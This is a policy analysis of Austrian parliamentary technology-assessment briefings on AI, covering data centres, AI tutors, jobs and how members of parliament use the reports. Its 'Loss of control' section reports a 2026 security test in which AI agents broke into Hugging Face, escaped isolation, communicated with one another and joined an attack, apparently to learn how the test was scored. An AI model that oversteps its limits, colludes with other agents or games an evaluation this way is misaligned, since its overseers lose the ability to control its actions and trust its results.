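Better technology has made German data centres more efficient, but their total electricity demand has still grown. In 2010 they used 1.82 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers, and later only 1.52. Fischer and colleagues see a rebound effect, in which cheaper operation encourages more use. They add that AI can save electricity elsewhere by helping to balance the grid, although estimates of the savings vary widely.

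Austria had 68 data centres in October 2025, compared with 529 in Germany and about 5,400 in the United States. It can offer investors electricity that is around 80 per cent renewable, cool mountain air and good district heating networks, which could take up the waste heat. However, the waste heat is at 30 to 40 degrees and the networks need at least 85, so operators would have to install powerful heat pumps. A company is building an AI data centre near Salzburg that will run entirely on hydropower. The briefing does not mention that this hydropower will be unavailable to other customers, so the project's effect on emissions depends on how the electricity that replaces it is generated.

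The EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing power to publish their efficiency figures since May 2024, and Austria introduced a voluntary environmental label in the same year. Fischer and colleagues consider voluntary labels insufficient and call for binding minimum standards. Parliament could also attach conditions on waste heat and recycling to subsidies and planning rules. Fischer and colleagues propose a study of data centres' environmental effects, including those of mining and chip production. Parliament could use the study to develop criteria for where new centres should go. This is one of the more practical proposals in the series, because authorities could apply such criteria to individual projects.

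### Tutors in schools

The other new AI topic of November 2025 was tutoring software and whether it can make education fairer. An AI tutor analyses a pupil's answers to find the causes of mistakes, adjusts the difficulty and pace of the exercises, and gives immediate feedback. Language models have made these programs better at interpreting complicated questions and giving explanations in ordinary language. Children whose parents cannot help with homework or pay for private lessons might gain the most.

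Fischer and colleagues cite early studies in which pupils reported more motivation and better progress in mathematics, languages and science. They point out that these results rest mainly on the learners' own accounts, which is a serious weakness. A pleasant program that always has an answer ready may well make pupils think they have learned more than they have.

AI tutors could instead make inequality worse in several ways. Well-equipped schools and families will adopt them sooner. A system trained on unrepresentative data may misjudge pupils who speak another language at home. Weak pupils are less likely to notice when a tutor agrees with their mistakes. Fischer and colleagues add that tutors do little for creativity or social skills, and that schools which introduce them mainly to save money may put all pupils through the same predefined exercises.

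This matters in Austria because success at school there depends heavily on family background. The education ministry presented a package on AI in schools in 2023, and more than 100 pilot schools have been trying out AI learning systems with the University of Graz. Fischer and colleagues recommend evaluating the pilots, training teachers and giving priority to schools with many disadvantaged pupils. They also suggest a national forum on AI and fairness in education, based at Parliament or run with the Academy of Sciences, ITA's parent body. The evaluation should come first, because it could provide the evidence that existing studies lack if it compared test results at pilot schools with those at similar schools without AI tutors.

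### Jobs, beginners and lost skills

Philipp Frey and Bettina-Johanna Krings of ITAS wrote the most recent of these briefings, ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), for the May 2026 report. They begin by noting that large technology companies have announced job cuts in connection with AI, but that a 2025 study by Challapally and others found no measurable return on generative AI in about 95 per cent of the organisations it examined. Some companies had to rehire staff.

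Frey and Krings explain why forecasts are so uncertain. Many studies are based on which tasks a machine could technically do, and so underestimate how hard it is to introduce one. Many also rely on standard job descriptions, which leave out informal tasks and knowledge gained from experience. Economic models need further assumptions about investment, growth and how quickly companies adopt the technology. Independent researchers have little access to models still in development, so the companies that sell AI strongly influence the debate.

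They nevertheless see three recurring trends. First, AI affects knowledge work more than earlier automation did, including well-paid work in finance, law and computing. Stefan Strauß of ITA made a similar point about cognitive work in a 2025 radio interview, according to ITA (2026). Second, women more often work in the affected occupations, such as administration. Third, people starting their careers may find it harder to get jobs, because entry-level positions involve simpler tasks that rely on book learning, which AI can replace more easily than experience.

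This last trend leads to the briefing's best argument, which is about the loss of skills. Someone with judgement and experience has to check what an AI system produces. People acquire both in junior positions, by doing the simpler work themselves and learning from older colleagues. If a company uses AI to save on junior staff, or if its juniors let AI do their work, the company may later lack people who can supervise the system. Experienced staff can lose skills as well. Frey and Krings cite a 2025 study of doctors who carried out colonoscopies with AI, though it was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have played a part. If staff also have to check more cases in less time, the rule that a human makes the final decision becomes a formality.

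Frey and Krings are less careful when they call job losses in the near future likely, having written that the evidence hardly allows any projection. They argue that studies which expect job gains and losses to balance out assume that AI will speed up economic growth considerably, and no such growth is visible. But weak growth may also mean that AI is not yet having much effect, as the finding about the 95 per cent also suggests, in which case it would not be replacing many workers either.

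American figures from late 2026, which do not cover Austria, support the caution more than the prediction. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, which is few for an economy of that size, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November. But hiring had stalled, and a count of layoffs leaves out graduates who were never hired. The figures are compatible with the briefing's concern about beginners, although a weak economy could have the same effect.

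A study for the Federal Chancellery, cited by ITA, found that Austria specialises in several industries with high exposure to AI, including financial services, consulting, mechanical engineering and pharmaceuticals. The country's ageing population gives employers another reason to automate. Frey and Krings want the social partners to help shape the change, and they support an AI observatory for the labour market. Researchers had already drawn up a plan for one for the labour ministry in 2024.

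According to the report, training is necessary but cannot do much if jobs disappear on a large scale. The report therefore discusses more jobs in care, public spending to stimulate the economy and a stronger welfare state, and notes that OpenAI itself has suggested higher taxes on capital and shorter working hours on full pay. It formally proposes a study of how these measures could fit together. The observatory seems more urgent, because Parliament cannot choose sensibly between retraining and a larger welfare state until it knows which jobs are disappearing.

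### Loss of control

None of these five briefings discusses whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems. The omission is most noticeable in the briefing on agents, which are software that pursues goals without close supervision. The four risks it covers are that agents could make mistakes, leak data, serve the provider or cause damage for which nobody is liable. It leaves out the risk that an agent competently pursues a goal its operators did not want.

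Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, appears at the end of the May 2026 report. Fischer and colleagues reviewed 67 recent publications by other members of the EPTA network and recommended twelve to Parliament, including *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*, which the Norwegian Board of Technology published in December 2025. The recommendation is one line in a table, but one criterion for the list was that no specific study for Austria existed yet, so the institutes evidently regard the lack of an Austrian study as a gap.

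The briefings do not give a reason for their emphasis. Their selection criteria may partly explain it, since they favour topics connected with Austria and within Parliament's powers, and Austria does not build the most advanced models. But the criteria cannot be the whole explanation, because another new topic in May 2026 was the crowding of satellites in orbit, where a chain of collisions could knock out important systems. Austria cannot prevent that alone either, yet the authors suggest that it could take a leading role in international cooperation.

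Researchers at ITAS have given more substantial reasons in work they did not write for Parliament. Publications from the institute's project *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* examine the hidden assumptions and the rhetoric behind warnings of an existential risk. The researchers argue that speculation about the worst possible outcome gets in the way of regulating the harm AI already does. They would rather study how companies and authorities build AI into society, because any future development, good or bad, has to start from there. This is a reasonable way for a small parliamentary service to set priorities, and it suits the institutes' reliance on published evidence.

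The same project also presented the opposing view in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, in which Heil (2024) interviewed the writer Karl von Wendt, who takes the warnings seriously. Von Wendt pointed out that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had signed one of them. Kahneman was not an AI expert but knew a great deal about the mental weaknesses that make people misjudge new and very large risks. This is an argument against waiting for familiar evidence, though it does not show how large the risk is.

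Events in 2026 have weakened the claim that the subject is speculative. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though far from a catastrophe, and it happened at a company whose products Austrians use.

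Parliament can address the risk of an agent exceeding its instructions alongside present harms. ITAS recommends looking at who uses AI, for what and under whose supervision, and this approach works just as well for that risk. The next revision of the briefing on agents could therefore cover it without any change of method. Parliament could also commission a summary of the Norwegian study adapted to Austrian conditions, an option that Fischer and colleagues mention in a footnote.

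## How members of parliament commission and use the reports

Many briefings end by proposing a longer study, and members of parliament decide which of these to commission. Parliament has ordered at least six full studies since 2017. The two latest deal with AI, one covering generative AI and democracy and the other the digital transformation of public administration. Information on what members have done with the results is much harder to find.

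### Who can order a study

ITA's *Press Conference* (2023) names two bodies that can commission a study. One is the advisory board for foresight and technology assessment, which consists of the parliamentary director (the head of Parliament's administration) and one member from each parliamentary group. The National Council has five groups, so the board has six members. The other body is a committee, where the leading members of the groups decide. Both need a consensus, so any group can block a study.

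The rule protects the smaller groups, because a government majority cannot order a study just to support its own bill. No group can later dismiss the findings by saying that its opponents chose the question. The rule also suits ITA, whose client is Parliament as a whole rather than a coalition that may lose the next election. But an opposition group cannot order a study of something the government does not want examined.

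The need for consensus probably favours subjects on which the parties have no fixed positions yet, and dangers that threaten all of them, such as blackouts and cyberattacks. Some contentious topics have still been chosen, since the groups have to agree only on the question and can hope for different answers. ITA described 5G and blackouts as highly explosive topics, and the generative AI study examined how parties campaign.

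The study that Frey and Krings proposed in May 2026, on how measures against job losses could fit together, would be harder to get approved. The measures they discuss include a stronger welfare state and higher taxes on capital, over which Austrian parties have long disagreed, so at least one group might prefer that nobody study them. If the proposal were refused, outsiders would probably never learn of it, because there seems to be no public record of proposals that the board has turned down. When a subject is missing, they cannot tell whether a group blocked it or the board ranked it lower.

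At the press conference in January 2023, Nentwich announced that the service would add international comparisons and "very short studies", which members can commission when they quickly need a sound basis for a decision. Members had reason to want something faster, since more than a year passed between ITA's announcement of the generative AI study and its publication. ITA's *New parliamentary study on generative AI and democracy* (2024) nevertheless called it a short study. Nentwich did not say how long a very short study would be or whether every group would have to agree to it. If they did, the format may be hardest to use when a question is both urgent and disputed. No very short study on AI seems to have appeared yet.

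### What politicians have said

At the press conference, Wolfgang Sobotka, then president of the National Council and a member of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), said that all parliamentary groups wanted to continue the project. He believed this showed that members trusted evidence-based advice.

Christian Hafenecker of the right-wing populist Freedom Party (FPÖ), who chaired the committee on research, innovation and digitalisation, looked forward to "fast and flexible" cooperation. He said the service would help politicians make better-founded decisions about technology, both in legislation and in spending taxpayers' money. He also wanted to give the reports "even more" room in the committee's meetings, which implies that the committee was already discussing them.

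This account comes from ITA, which had just won the contract, and politicians rarely criticise a service on the day they relaunch it. Hafenecker's support is still notable because his party, the FPÖ, was in opposition at the time and can veto any study under the consensus rule. A later survey also found that FPÖ members trust scientists much less than other politicians do.

There are no known comparable statements about the service from the Social Democrats (SPÖ), the Greens or the liberal NEOS. All groups agreed to the generative AI study, so this lack of statements hardly suggests opposition.

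### Motions, speeches and committees

The National Council elected in September 2024 has dealt with AI several times, but no known motion or speech cites one of the AI briefings. On 24 September 2025 it adopted the resolution *She goes AI* (2025), requesting a package of measures from the government to counter gender bias in AI and bring more women into the field. A motion on the same subject cited Statistics Austria figures that 20.6 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men say they know a lot about AI.

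On the same day a Green member complained in the Austrian Parliament (2025) that the country still had no AI authority, although it should have had one since 2 August. The Greens introduced a motion with 14 specific points. Members have also used motions to pursue other AI questions:

- **The AI Act.** One motion in the Austrian Parliament urges the government to defend the Act's high level of protection in Brussels and finally set up the authority. Its sources include newspaper reporting.
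- **Lobbying.** The members behind a motion against weaker EU digital rules cited the campaign group LobbyControl, which found that the digital industry's spending on lobbying had risen from 113 million euros in 2023 to 151 million in 2025.
- **Copyright.** Another motion in the Austrian Parliament calls for a legal right to direct payment when generative AI services use people's works. Here the members referred to a copyright initiative.

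Members write motions to press a demand, and a recent news story or a striking figure supports a demand better than a balanced briefing from the year before. They may also learn about a subject from a briefing and then cite the source it drew on.

The closest thing to a visible link concerns digital sovereignty. Nentwich wrote a briefing on it for the Austrian Parliament (2018) and updated it in November 2022, advising the state to prepare for the failure of important digital functions and consider how to keep control of its own infrastructure. On 12 December 2025, the National Council unanimously adopted a resolution on strengthening the administration's digital sovereignty (Austrian Parliament, 2025). In the debate, one speaker called the state the country's largest IT customer and argued that it could strengthen domestic companies by buying open-source systems, whose code anyone can inspect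 and adapt (Austrian Parliament, 2025). The governing parties also wanted the government to report to Parliament on its progress every six months.

In June 2026, ITA finished a study for Parliament on the digital transformation of public administration, *Digitale Transformation der öffentlichen Verwaltung in Österreich* (Allhutter, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). ITA's *Digital Transformation of Public Administration* (2026) summarises the study's advice as close cooperation between all levels of government, targeted use of open-source systems and clear rules for AI.

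The dates do not establish that the programme influenced members, though the sequence suggests it. The study came out six months after the resolution, so members could not have relied on its final report. It is also unclear when Parliament ordered the study, and Parliament may have ordered it because members were already interested in the subject. Nentwich noted in the updated version of the 2018 briefing that the EU had long been discussing digital sovereignty, so members could easily have taken up the subject without ITA's help. The study may be more useful from now on, because members can compare its advice with what the government tells them every six months.

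Members are more likely to use a six-page briefing in committee than in the plenary, but committees do much of their work in private. There is no known record of a committee presentation on any of the AI briefings. Members and their staff can also read a briefing before a meeting, or base a question to a minister on it, without leaving a public record that they used it. The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence that the reports went unread.

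### What happened to the generative AI study

The generative AI study is a better test because several of its proposals require Parliament itself to act. The advisory board commissioned it before the 2024 election. Members had a personal interest in the subject and asked ITA to examine how deepfakes harm individuals, including how people use them to discredit or blackmail politicians.

ITA announced the study's results on 17 March 2025. By then Austria had a new National Council, which had not ordered the study. The government had taken office two weeks earlier, after the parties had spent about five months forming it, and ministers and committees were just starting work.

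There is no known debate on the study in the new Parliament, in plenary or in committee, and no sign that the National Council has set up the proposed commission of inquiry on democracy and AI. The closest event was *Demokratie braucht Zukunft* (2024) ("Democracy needs a future"), a hearing that the Federal Council, Parliament's second chamber, held on 12 November 2024. It took place two months before ITA finished the study, so it cannot have been a response to it. The hearing was a single event of about four hours, whereas a commission of inquiry would normally work over a longer period.

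When Fischer and colleagues updated ITA's briefing on generative AI in May 2026, they referred readers to the study. Their section on the subject's relevance for Parliament mentions plans for more AI in the school curriculum, a new centre, AI Factory Austria, to serve science, business and the administration, and the government's plans for AI in public offices. It does not mention any step that Parliament took because of the study. This is further evidence that Parliament took none, though only indirect, because ITA had good reason to report such a step if it knew of one.

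ITA may have made the study harder to take up by overstating one of its proposals. ITA's *Generative AI* (2025) said the researchers were proposing a general ban on political microtargeting with AI, but Nentwich and colleagues had listed the ban among the matters Parliament should discuss. Parties that use targeted advertising could more easily have agreed to discuss a ban than to support one. It is unknown whether this put anyone off, and the new members may have had other priorities. They adopted a resolution on women in AI about six months after the study was published, so AI was not too new or too technical for them.

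### How members respond to experts

Josef Lolacher studied the broader question of what politicians do when scientific advice and public opinion conflict. His research was part of the Austrian Parliament's *Forschungsjahr im Parlament 2024*, a scheme that gives a selected researcher help from parliamentary staff and access to their resources.

For *Do members of parliament listen to experts or ordinary citizens?* (2025), Lolacher invited all 183 members of the National Council to complete an anonymous survey in March and April 2025. Fifty-one did so, or 28 per cent, which is a normal rate for such surveys but too few people to analyse the survey's experiment properly. Lolacher therefore extended the survey to Austria's provincial parliaments, where 136 of 440 members took part. A separate survey of 3,000 eligible voters allowed a comparison with the public. Lolacher also interviewed selected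 members of every group in the National Council.

Respondents rated their trust in "scientists in general" on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 7 (complete):

| Respondents | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Greens | 6.21 |
| NEOS | 5.94 |
| ÖVP | 5.58 |
| SPÖ | 5.51 |
| FPÖ | 4.21 |
| All members surveyed | 5.43 |
| Public | 5.11 |

The gap between politicians and the public is small compared with the gap between the FPÖ and the other parties. FPÖ members rated their fellow citizens higher (4.86) than they rated scientists.

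The experiment used six policy proposals. Most experts and most of the public agreed on three of them, including investment in early childhood education, but disagreed on the other three: a cap on rents, a carbon tax and a ban on genetic engineering. Members first stated their views on all six. After some unrelated questions, each member saw four of the proposals again. For each one, the member was randomly assigned to learn what the public thought, what experts recommended, both or neither. Lolacher then asked whether members supported the proposal and how they would vote.

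Learning the majority opinion had no discernible effect on members' support for the three disputed proposals. Expert advice had a clear effect only on support for rent caps. Members who learned that most economists advise against caps became less supportive, even if they also learned that most people wanted one. Expert advice slightly raised support for the carbon tax, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance, and Lolacher found no reliable effect on support for the genetic engineering ban.

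Lolacher concludes that members respond more to expert knowledge than to public opinion, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because it mainly concerns rent caps. Lolacher also notes that members may already have known what the public thought, in which case the information could not have changed their minds, however much they cared about public opinion.

In the interviews, members from different parties rejected the idea that experts should make political decisions, insisting that responsibility must lie with people whom voters can hold to account. An SPÖ member said that expertise alone does not confer democratic legitimacy. A Green member recalled how the COVID-19 pandemic had overwhelmed experts who were given a political task, and spoke of an "extremely large translation gap" between science and politics. ITA's briefings are largely meant to close that gap.

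None of this measures the influence of the briefings. Lolacher tested general statements of expert opinion on six proposals, none of them about AI, and did not test ITA's reports. Members learn from such a statement which side most experts take on a yes-or-no question. A briefing on AI agents or data centres usually describes opportunities and risks over several pages and then recommends more research, so it often gives members no clear position to adopt. Almost three quarters of the respondents sit in provincial parliaments, for which ITA does not write the reports. Members also answered privately about a hypothetical vote, but in a real vote they usually follow their party.

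Based on the survey, a general distrust of science is an unlikely reason for members to ignore the reports, except perhaps in the FPÖ. Researchers could adapt Lolacher's design to test the briefings directly by giving one to a random half of the members and then asking all of them about its subject. But if only 51 members took part again, the test would detect only a large effect.
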